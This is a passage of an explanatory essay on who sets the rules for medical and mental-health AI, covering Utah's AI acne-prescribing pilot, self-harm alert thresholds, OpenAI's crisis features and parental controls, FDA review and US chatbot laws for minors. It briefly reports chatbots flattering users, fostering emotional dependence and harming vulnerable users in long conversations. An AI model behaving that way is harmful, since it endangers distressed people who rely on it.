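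Nolla's pilot goes further than renewals because the AI makes a diagnosis and starts a treatment. An adult scans their face with the app and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight topical drugs and prepares a prescription. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, has severe acne, or is pregnant or breastfeeding. HealthDay reports that the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports Nolla's claim that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist.

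According to HealthDay, prescriptions are reviewed before issue for the first 100 patients and weekly after issue for the next 400, and then at least 10% are checked each month. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription, according to the state's FAQ. The pilot can apply to move to the next stage only if the AI and the doctors agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no hard stops. The second condition would catch a system that prescribed to everyone. But if only ten of the first 100 patients had a reason to be stopped, a system that caught all ten could still miss up to about a quarter of such patients in the long run.

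The same arithmetic applies to rare harms. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing none. Dividing three by the number of patients gives approximately this upper limit. With 500 patients and no serious events, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or one in 167. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, Nolla would need about 30,000 patients without a serious event, and someone would have to check that none had occurred. Checking a monthly sample won't help much. If two of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, a random check of 100 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

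How much evidence is enough depends on how bad the harm would be. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, points out that the likeliest side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling. Most people would accept a fairly uncertain risk of peeling skin in exchange for treatment this week, and they can stop using the cream. An uncertain risk of internal bleeding is much harder to accept, so a trial with 100 patients could be adequate for acne cream but far too small for apixaban. This is the strongest version of the case for delegation because it requires more proof where a mistake would do more harm.

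John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, isn't persuaded even in this case. He told reporters that an AI practising medicine alone should meet the same very high standards as humans, and that he doesn't think it can. That seems too sweeping for a mild acne gel, since people can already buy some versions without a prescription.

That objection is stronger against the companies' plans to expand. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to treat patients from age 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs. Regulators would learn very little about hormonal contraceptives, which can cause blood clots, from a good record with acne cream, so each of these extensions would need its own evidence. Utah's commerce commissioner, Margaret Busse,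 said in October that the state didn't yet know which clinical decisions AI should never make, but FOX 13 News also quotes her as wanting "a human involved somewhere".

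## What developers decide through design, and whether they should

Utah officials negotiated with Doctronic over which drugs its AI could renew and how many renewals doctors had to check. Most developers make such decisions alone, and patients and clinicians rarely learn what the developers chose.

Developers decide early on what the system should predict. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes software that selected patients for extra care, using past medical spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients with insurance used fewer services than white patients, perhaps because they faced obstacles to care or distrusted the health system. The software therefore underestimated how much care they needed, and could have done so even if it had predicted spending perfectly.

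Developers also choose the training data. Google trained DermAssist, its app for skin conditions, on 16,530 samples, of which 46 showed the darkest type of skin. The set used to check the app's accuracy had one such sample out of 4,146, which is too few to estimate an error rate for that skin type.

Developers of language models choose the people who teach the model how to answer. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, report that OpenAI relied on only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an earlier model. They also show how easily a short instruction can steer a model's answer. Their main example is a 14-year-old boy who is short, with no known medical cause, and might take growth hormone. Two years of daily injections could gain him a couple of centimetres or nothing. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as his doctor, his insurer and his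 parents in turn. A company could write such an instruction into a product, where the family would never see it.

Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports that Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, thinks human feedback raises a deeper ethical problem than biased data because it teaches a system whose perspective to put first.

### Where Leah's threshold comes from

The app that estimated a 12% chance of Leah harming herself needs a decision threshold. Suppose it can either alert her counsellor or do nothing. Let p be the chance that she will come to harm, M the cost of a miss (staying silent when an alert was needed) and F the cost of a false alarm. These costs include distress and lost trust as well as money. The app should alert the counsellor when the expected cost of silence is greater than the expected cost of an alert:

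p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives p > F / (F + M), so the threshold is

t = F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold | Leah, at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No alert |
| 4 | 20% | No alert |
| 9 | 10% | Alert |
| 19 | 5% | Alert |

For Leah, the two options come out equal when a missed crisis is about 7.3 times as bad as a needless intrusion. The company could not work out whether the true ratio is four or nine, however much data it had about her, because the ratio depends on how much weight each harm deserves.

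Part of the ratio is factual, though, because the harm of a miss should include only what an alert would have prevented. If self-harm is 18 times as bad as a false alarm and an alert prevents it half the time, the ratio is nine and the app should alert the counsellor. If an alert works only a quarter of the time, the ratio falls to 4.5, the threshold rises to about 18%, and the app should not alert them. Researchers can study how well alerts work, and a company that hasn't looked at this is guessing at facts as well as values.

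Each of the app's possible actions also needs its own threshold. Offering Leah a breathing exercise she doesn't need wastes a few seconds of her time, while a needless message to her mother might stop Leah confiding in anyone.

Health systems often choose thresholds differently. For *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators at three American health systems. Two of the systems were trying out a model that predicts suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit. HealthPartners gave case managers a weekly list of people in the top 2.5% of risk. Kaiser Permanente Washington flagged patients above the 95th percentile with upcoming appointments.

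A percentile cut-off lets managers estimate how many people their staff will have to contact, which is useful when staff are scarce. But it obscures the value judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a patient right at the cut-off had a 2% chance of attempting suicide (an invented figure), the clinic would be treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there believed it was.

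Developers don't fully control such a system once a clinic adopts it. When HealthPartners' case managers had trouble reaching people by phone, its leaders limited the calls to members who had been active in case management within the past two years. The share of completed assessments went up, but the programme reached fewer people. Someone with a very high score could now go without a call because of a rule that wasn't part of the model.

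### Letting patients set the threshold

Software that reads medical scans usually estimates the probability of cancer and recommends follow-up if it exceeds a threshold of, say, 80%. The doctor sees neither the probability nor the threshold, which programmers often set. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) uses this example to explain an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors. They argue that one threshold can't suit every patient, because some dread a missed cancer while others would do a great deal to avoid unnecessary surgery.

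Creel and her co-authors want the software to give the doctor the probability, so the doctor can apply a threshold that suits the patient. A short questionnaire beforehand would ask, for instance, whether the patient would rather risk complications from treating a harmless tumour than miss a dangerous one. They oppose letting software personalise the threshold and then act without a doctor, and patient groups at Stanford and Washington University also disliked the idea.

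Turning such answers into a number is hard. Stanford HAI gives the example of a 90% threshold for someone averse to treatment. By the formula above, this person would have to think an unnecessary procedure is nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Hardly anyone who says "keep me out of the hospital" means that. A doctor could instead tell a patient that 10 in 100 women with her result have cancer, and ask whether she would want a biopsy at that risk. If she says yes, she accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, and her threshold is 10% or lower.

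Even then, her answer may depend on the wording. Telling her that 90 in 100 such women are healthy gives the same information but may lead to a different choice. She may also not know that screening sometimes finds cancers that would never have caused her problems. Some people have no settled preference, so somebody else still has to choose a default for the software. Yu and colleagues add that asking each patient takes a lot of time. Researchers often use averages from population surveys instead, but an individual's preferences may differ from the average.

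The probability may also be less exact than it looks. If a model was trained on data from few patients like this one, an output that reflected its uncertainty might be "somewhere between 5% and 25%", a range that includes most of the disputed thresholds.

These are reasons to design the questions carefully, not to put the programmer's preference ahead of the patient's. For cancer scans, Creel and her co-authors seem right. Alerts about self-harm are more difficult because other people bear some of the burden. If every user asked for an alert at 1% risk, counsellors would have no time for users at 40%. A person may also want different things when calm than in a crisis. Users could reasonably choose a threshold in advance, within limits set by the developer or clinic.

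### ChatGPT's rules for distress

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company writes detailed guides to ideal and undesired answers, trains the model on them and then measures how often it complies. The guides cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Under these guides, for example, ChatGPT should avoid affirming delusions and should direct people at risk of suicide to crisis helplines.

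In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, an updated GPT-5's answers matched the company's own idea of good behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. A psychiatrist who thought ChatGPT recommended helplines too readily might fail some of the answers that passed OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance affect how strongly ChatGPT encourages people to keep using it. OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing, and trains the model to encourage contact with other people. ChatGPT may also suggest a break after long use. Many people will welcome this, but it reflects a view about how people should live. A housebound man who finds most of his company online might resent ChatGPT telling him to see his friends.

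OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that resembles Leah's case, except that it is for adults who have chosen it. (Parents of teenagers can get separate alerts through linked accounts.) It works as follows:

1. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
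3. Trained reviewers look at the case, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message that mentions self-harm in general terms and includes no transcript.

The user decides whether to have a contact and who it is, but OpenAI decides what is serious enough for an alert. Its announcement gives no numerical threshold. An adult can't choose whether the contact is alerted only when he describes a plan or earlier, when he seems to be getting worse. Offering that choice would let the threshold reflect some of the user's values without requiring him to know probability theory.

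OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate false positives to catch enough dangerous conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts weekly users at more than one billion, so the same share would now be about 1.5 million people a week.

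Suppose a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else (both figures are invented). Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 499. Almost four in five flags would be mistaken, so the human reviewers in the third step would have many errors to catch.

Whether people can find the feature also matters. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up may be challenging for someone in crisis. Futurism's *OpenAI Says It Will Let Users Add Trusted Contacts*, written before the launch, pointed out that users would first have to realise that a chatbot might affect their mental health, and then want a loved one to know. Some people confide in ChatGPT because they don't want anyone to know. An option that is hard to find in the settings will mostly reach people who planned ahead,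 and they may not be the ones who need it most.

### Clinical advisers and the expert council

OpenAI consults a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the 2025 changes by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. When they judged whether answers were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Random judgements would agree half the time, so the experts share some standards. But OpenAI still had to choose what the model should learn from the roughly one in four answers they disagreed about.

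In September 2026, the company released MentalHealthBench, a public test it built with more than 80 licensed specialists. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* explains that, for each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, two specialists independently wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, and a third reviewed them. If a man says he feels low and doesn't want anyone contacted, a reply might earn 6 points for respecting his wish and lose 4 for failing to ask about suicidal thoughts, for a total of +2. If the specialists had swapped the two weights, the same reply would score −2. The weights therefore work much like the cost ratio in Leah's threshold.

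OpenAI also asked 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about conversations that weren't acute. The company concluded that such views can complement clinical judgement but can't replace it. That is sensible for judging whether an answer is clinically safe, but people who have lived through a crisis may know better than a psychiatrist which replies would have made them close the app.

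The choice of test cases matters as well. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examines HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test with 5,000 conversations, 332 of them about mental health. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of those 332, suicidal crises 4.5% and psychosis 0.9%. That is about three conversations on psychosis, so a model could fail all of them and its overall score would barely change.

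OpenAI has a separate council of researchers who study technology and wellbeing. It advises on matters such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, and individual members helped decide which parental controls to build first. The council cannot stop a product. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an erotic mode for adults within hours of the launch of the company's wellbeing council. All eight council members warned that the mode could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept working on the mode, then postponed its launch indefinitely in March 2026.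 The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company cited other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said the mode was still coming. The council's objection may have contributed to the delay, but its unanimous warning didn't stop the work, so it had influence but no authority to decide.

### Should developers have this authority?

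Developers can argue that somebody has to choose a default and that they are best placed to choose it. A counsellor sees a few dozen troubled teenagers a year, while a company can test a rule on thousands of simulated conversations and watch what happens after release. It can also correct a mistake for all its users at once. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model associated with several cases of serious harm after long conversations. It also reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model.

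Those percentages are the company's own, but some independent evidence supports them. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from several companies. In August 2026, it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less obvious ones, such as role-play about suicide. Transluce relied partly on the developers OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymised information about how people use their chatbots.

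Because developers can change a product for everyone, their mistakes can also spread quickly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI adjusted a product with hundreds of millions of users and inadvertently destabilised some of them.

Developers also have a commercial reason to make their chatbots hard to leave, because more use generally means more revenue. Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder. The commercial effect on an alert threshold is harder to predict. A missed suicide may bring a lawsuit, while a needless alert mostly harms the user, which gives the company a reason to lower the threshold. But if alerts drive customers away, the company has a reason to raise it. Either way, the company would not be weighing the harms as Leah does.

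A chatbot company also lacks a doctor's professional duty of loyalty, and nobody elected it. Altman defended the erotic mode by writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." He was arguing for fewer restrictions on adults, but the point applies equally to a company deciding how much emotional reliance is too much.

Testing and monitoring give developers a good claim to decide how to build a system that detects distress, but no special claim to decide how many false alarms one missed crisis is worth. At a minimum, a company could publish the ratio behind its threshold and explain who chose it. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a broader proposal called "Values In the Model", a label that would report how a system handles test cases in which values conflict. A hospital could then see, for instance, that a program usually makes the choice most insurers would make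 when most patients would choose differently. The label wouldn't show whether the program suited a particular patient, but it would give her doctor something to ask about.

### What companies may release without the FDA's permission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and some decision support for health professionals. The FDA would therefore have to treat different versions of Leah's app differently.

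| What the app does | Likely category | FDA review before release |
|---|---|---|
| Offers breathing exercises to help her relax and makes no claim about any disorder | Wellness tool | Not needed |
| Suggests next steps to a therapist and shows the basis for each, so that the therapist can check it | Decision support that isn't a device | Not needed |
| Claims to diagnose or treat depression | Medical device | Usually needed |

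Leah's 12% score is harder to classify. The exclusion for decision support requires that a therapist be able to independently review the basis for the score, which she can't do if she can't tell how the software reached it. If the app shows the score to Leah, that exclusion doesn't apply, because it covers only recommendations to professionals.

Many developers try to stay outside FDA review by presenting their products as general wellness or as decision support that isn't a device, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). A company might change "treats anxiety" to "helps you unwind" without changing the software. General-purpose chatbots are even harder to classify because the same product can help someone plan dinner and talk them through a panic attack. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which can draw on users' medical records, and said it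 would support medical care, not replace it. According to Behavioral Health Business' *What ChatGPT’s Health Focus Means for Behavioral Health* (2026), some users might still treat it as a replacement for therapy.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The agency warned that such products could miss suicidal thoughts, misidentify symptoms or foster unhealthy attachments. The committee debated which products should need authorisation, what clinical evidence developers should provide, and how they should monitor software that changes after release. The National Law Review reported that, as of July 2026, the FDA's guidance still had no definitive position on generative AI.

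FDA review somewhat appeals to developers, because authorisation shows doctors and parents that someone outside the company has checked the product. But most political pressure is for lighter regulation. In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress to override many state AI laws and avoid heavy federal requirements. The framework makes an exception for children, and AI services that minors are likely to use would have to include features that reduce the risk of self-harm.

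## When a young person may decide without a parent

Leah's wellbeing app estimates a 12% chance that she will harm herself, and she may not want her mother to know. Her mother would have no right to know if Leah were 30, but because Leah is 16, her parents, her school and the company can each claim some authority over whether to tell her mother. Courts and legislatures have dealt for decades with teenagers who want help in private, but they were thinking of help given in doctors' surgeries and counselling rooms.

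### Gillick competence and similar rules

In the early 1980s, an English mother, Victoria Gillick, asked the courts to stop doctors from giving her daughters contraceptive advice or treatment without her consent while they were under 16. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1985, by three to two. Lord Scarman held that parents lose the right to decide about a treatment once their child has enough understanding and intelligence to fully grasp what the doctor proposes. A girl who asked for the pill had to understand the medical advice, the emotional consequences and the effect on her relationship with her parents.

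Lord Fraser added conditions. Before prescribing in confidence, the doctor had to be satisfied that the girl understood his advice, that he couldn't persuade her to tell her parents, that she would probably have sex anyway, that her health would probably suffer without his help, and that helping her was in her best interests.

Doctors in England now use the Gillick competence test for treatment in general, and whether a young person passes depends on the decision. A 14-year-old might be able to consent to a few sessions of counselling but not to a course of antidepressants. English law presumes that a person can consent to treatment from the age of 16, so Leah wouldn't have to pass the test there. A court could still overrule her if she refused life-saving treatment.

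American law generally requires a parent's consent to treat a minor, with exceptions. Courts in some states recognise the mature minor doctrine, which lets minors consent to treatment if they understand it and its risks. Tennessee's supreme court adopted the doctrine in 1987, in a case about a 17-year-old who had seen an osteopath about her back without her parents. The court presumed that children between 7 and 14 lack capacity and that older minors have it, but evidence about a particular child could overturn either presumption.

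Many states also have statutes on minors' consent to counselling. In California, a minor aged 12 or over can consent to outpatient counselling if the professional thinks the minor is mature enough to take part intelligently. The professional must involve a parent unless they decide, after talking to the minor, that doing so would be inappropriate.

Under Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, parents guide their children in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities", so authority should shift gradually to the child as she matures. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them on matters that affect her, and requires adults to give them due weight according to her age and maturity. This right to be heard is weaker than a right to decide.

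All these rules depend on an adult who can judge the particular child. Under Gillick and the California statute, the doctor or counsellor makes that judgement, and under the mature minor doctrine a court can check the doctor's judgement afterwards. The convention leaves much of the judgement to parents, but a professional or judge still has to weigh the child's views when the family disagrees.

### When no professional is there

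Suppose Leah tells her school counsellor that she has thought about hurting herself and asks her not to tell her mother. The counsellor can ask what Leah thinks would happen if her mother found out. She may notice that Leah hasn't slept, or that Leah looks at her boyfriend before answering. She can offer to be in the room when Leah tells her mother, and check on her later that week. If the counsellor keeps the secret and Leah comes to harm, she will have to explain why she thought Leah could make that choice.

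A chatbot can ask most of the same questions, but it can rely only on what Leah types. It can't tell whether someone is sitting beside her, and the company may not even know that she is 16. Nobody at the company has judged her competent, so nobody is accountable for that judgement. Her consent would also be much vaguer than consent to a course of counselling, because the company can change how the app behaves after she agrees to use it.

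Companies and lawmakers mostly avoid assessing maturity by using age instead. The law does the same for driving and voting, where assessing everyone's maturity would take too long. Fixed ages are predictable, but they misclassify some mature 13-year-olds and some impulsive 17-year-olds. An age limit also settles only whether Leah may use the app, not whether she can decide what happens after she types something alarming.

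### Keeping minors away

One group wants to keep minors away from companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or confidant. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* quotes Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, who argues that chatbots create a false sense of intimacy by agreeing with everything children say. He thinks this may leave children less able than adults to use reason and restraint. If he is right, the product weakens the abilities that Gillick competence requires. Leah could fully understand what the app is in September and still be unable to step back from it by November.

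Recent test results also support this group. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. The assessment rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe.

Supporters of protection doubt that parents can provide it themselves. Christ (2026), a peer specialist who supports teenagers online, points out in *How AI Disrupts the Teen Mental Health Field* that children usually understand the technology better than their parents and find loopholes, and that busy parents can't be solely responsible. He also cites internal Meta research that found parental controls had little effect on compulsive social media use.

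This group can reply to those who want confidential access for teenagers that confidentiality is only worth having if the confidant helps. A counsellor has a duty to break confidentiality if a life is at stake, while a chatbot that offers the same secrecy may have no such duty.

### Leaving it to parents

One view is that parents should decide whether a child uses a chatbot, and should be told if something goes badly wrong, because they know their children, have legal duties towards them and are there day to day. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and regards blanket bans and age verification as ineffective ideas carried over from social media.

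The argument against a ban to protect children is that it treats very different children alike, because a federal law can't distinguish between them as a parent usually can. For example, a 17-year-old who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot isn't in the same position as a lonely 12-year-old who has fallen in love with one.

Parents can also do things that neither a chatbot nor a crisis line can, such as locking up the medicines or sitting up all night. Even Lord Fraser required the doctor to try to persuade the girl to tell her parents. Defenders of parental authority accept that some homes are dangerous, but they would make an exception for those homes and keep the rule for everyone else.

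Laws that impose parental controls can conflict with parental authority, because a mother who thinks her 16-year-old deserves some privacy is also exercising that authority. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) makes this objection to a federal bill in its title.

### Letting young people seek help in confidence

An app that alerts parents could endanger a boy whose father hits him, or a girl whose parents would throw her out if they knew she was gay. Some of the teenagers Christ supports live in unsafe or unsupportive households, and he says online help is especially convenient for those in uncertain circumstances. State counselling laws address the same problem, since some teenagers would go without help if they had to ask a parent first.

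The argument also applies to teenagers with kind parents. If Leah expects the app to alert her mother, she may not tell it anything, and her mother won't find out. Nobody seems to have measured how many teenagers would stay silent for this reason, but even a small effect could cancel much of the benefit of alerts.

Supporters of self-determination argue that under a ban, some teenagers will lie about their age and get the adult product, which would have fewer safeguards than a version built for them. These supporters also object to parental authority, saying that an exception for dangerous homes works only if somebody knows the home is dangerous, and a teenager may never have mentioned it to the app.

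This is a strong case for a confidential way to get help, but a weaker one for a confidential chatbot. The counselling laws rely on a professional who assesses the minor and can break confidence when necessary. Christ wants teenagers in crisis to reach a human, and would ban the most human-like features of chatbots. The argument best supports letting teenagers talk to an app that readily connects them with a person their parents don't control.

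### Alerts, controls and age estimates

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent can invite a child aged 13 to 17 to link accounts, and Fortune (2026) reports that both must opt in. The parent can then set quiet hours, tighten content filters and switch off the chatbot's memory. According to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), parents can't read the conversations, and the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, had introduced similar controls in March 2025.

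OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* sets signs of acute distress as the threshold for alerting parents. Human reviewers check each case first, as they do before alerting an adult's trusted contact. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably arrive hours after the conversation. In 2026 OpenAI began notifying parents about eating disorders too and, as Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes, about teen accounts it closes over violence.

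OpenAI also estimates users' ages from signals such as when they are active, what they discuss and the age they give. Since August 2026, it has automatically moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 into a version with stronger protections, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after that launch. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent got an alert. Parents got alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

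OpenAI replied that the tests don't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. The company says it needs more than a user's claim to be 13 to determine their age, and that it applies some protections in the meantime. That is reasonable, since adults may make that claim as a joke or a test, but it doesn't explain why parents who had linked their accounts heard nothing. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it alone controls its findings.

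### Laws on minors and companion chatbots

The table summarises the main American measures. It uses the texts in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), and the accounts in Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026) and Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

| Measure | Main rules for under-18s | Status |
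|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break every three hours and limit sexual content | Signed October 2025. SB 1119 replaces these duties |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Risk assessments, a crisis protocol, limits on use that only a parent can change, and independent audits | Signed 10 September 2026. Most duties start in July 2027 |
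| New York's law | Bans chatbots from claiming human feelings, building emotional dependency or asking unprompted emotional questions | Signed October 2026. Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age verification | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Not law |

SB 243 also requires companies to refer suicidal users of any age to crisis services, but it gives parents no role. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed SB 243. According to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), the vetoed bill would have banned chatbots for minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations.

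SB 1119 gives parents much more control, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use earlier conversations. The rules loosen slightly at 16, so Leah could go back to old conversations, and the law wouldn't require the company to give her parents an off switch.

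Under the bill's compromise on alerts, a company that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It shouldn't notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child if it notifies the parent. The Office of Senator Padilla describes the bill as requiring notice to a parent, but a company can comply by offering the crisis line instead. An earlier version, summarised in an analysis by the California Legislature, would have made companies notify linked parents within 12 hours of a "substantial risk" of harm.

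Under the final rule, Leah would learn that the company was telling her mother, but she would have no say in it. Lord Fraser, by contrast, required a doctor to first try to persuade the girl to involve her parents. If the company later learns that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, with no stated exception for children whose homes are dangerous.

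The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that SB 1119 takes effect in January 2027 but that most of its duties begin in July. Based on the wording of the two laws, SB 243's requirement for break reminders seems to end six months before the replacement requirement begins.

California will have companies rely largely on age signals from phones and computers. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that operating systems must ask for age information when someone sets up an account, and give apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, when they request it. The bracket will be only as accurate as the information the person entered. Companies can avoid checking ages by giving every user the child protections.

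New York's ban on unprompted emotional questions could affect Leah's app more than any age limit would. The ban might stop a chatbot from drawing a child into dependence, but a counsellor who suspected Leah was suicidal would ask without waiting for her to raise the subject.

The GUARD Act comes closest to the protection view. It covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship or therapeutic communication, and companies could face fines of $250,000 per offence if their products push children towards self-harm. Newsmax reports that an amendment limited age verification to companion chatbots, but Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes House and Senate versions that require it for all AI chatbots. Senator Ted Cruz voted for the bill but has a rival bill based on accounts that parents manage.

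The House passed its own children's online safety package in June 2026, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called it "toothless". CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* notes that Congress has considered many chatbot bills and passed none.

### How often an alert would be right

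Suppose 100,000 young people use a chatbot in one week and 500 of them are in crisis. A detector has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80 in every 100 who are in crisis, and 95% specificity, so it wrongly flags 5 in every 100 who aren't. These figures are invented.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
| No alert | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

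Only 400 of the 5,375 alerts are right, or about 7%. The detector is still informative, because a flagged teenager has about a 1 in 13 chance of being in crisis, compared with 1 in 200 for users in general. But so few users are in crisis that even a 5% error rate among the rest produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.6%.

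If the company told parents automatically, about 12 families would get a false warning for each family that got a true one. By the threshold formula, that is worthwhile only if failing to warn parents about a real crisis is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Many parents would accept that ratio for a single message. But if false alarms occurred at random every week, a teenager who was never in crisis would have a 93% chance of setting off at least one in a year. In practice, the same teenagers would probably set them off repeatedly, such as those who are grieving or who write horror stories. After several false alarms, their parents might ignore a true warning.

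Some alerts would also go to parents whose reaction would harm the child. If 5% of parents were like this (another invented figure), they would receive about 269 of the week's alerts, and about 249 of those would concern a teenager who wasn't in crisis.

Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 10% of the true ones, parents would get about 609 alerts, of which 360, or 59%, would be right. However, missed crises would rise from 100 to 140. At ten minutes a case, the reviewers would need nearly 900 hours a week and would spend most of that time reading the private conversations of teenagers who were fine.

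Published evidence suggests that 80% sensitivity may be too high an estimate. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals its testers thought warranted, and showing someone a helpline is an easier step than alerting a parent. The alerts did far worse for new accounts, where none of the thirteen produced one. If each account had even a 20% chance of producing an alert, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 1 in 18.

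Waiting for weeks of history may be meant to reduce false alarms, since one dark message is weak evidence. If so, it fails a teenager who is already in crisis when she first opens the app.

Wrigley and Hanson, of the Future of Privacy Forum, note that many state laws require "evidence-based methods" for detecting self-harm risk, although no method is widely accepted outside clinics. SB 243 uses that phrase. They also note that language models often miss subtler signs of risk, as Transluce found. Outsiders can find missed crises by using alarming test prompts, but the false-alarm rate is harder for them to check because it depends on millions of ordinary conversations, which the companies hold.

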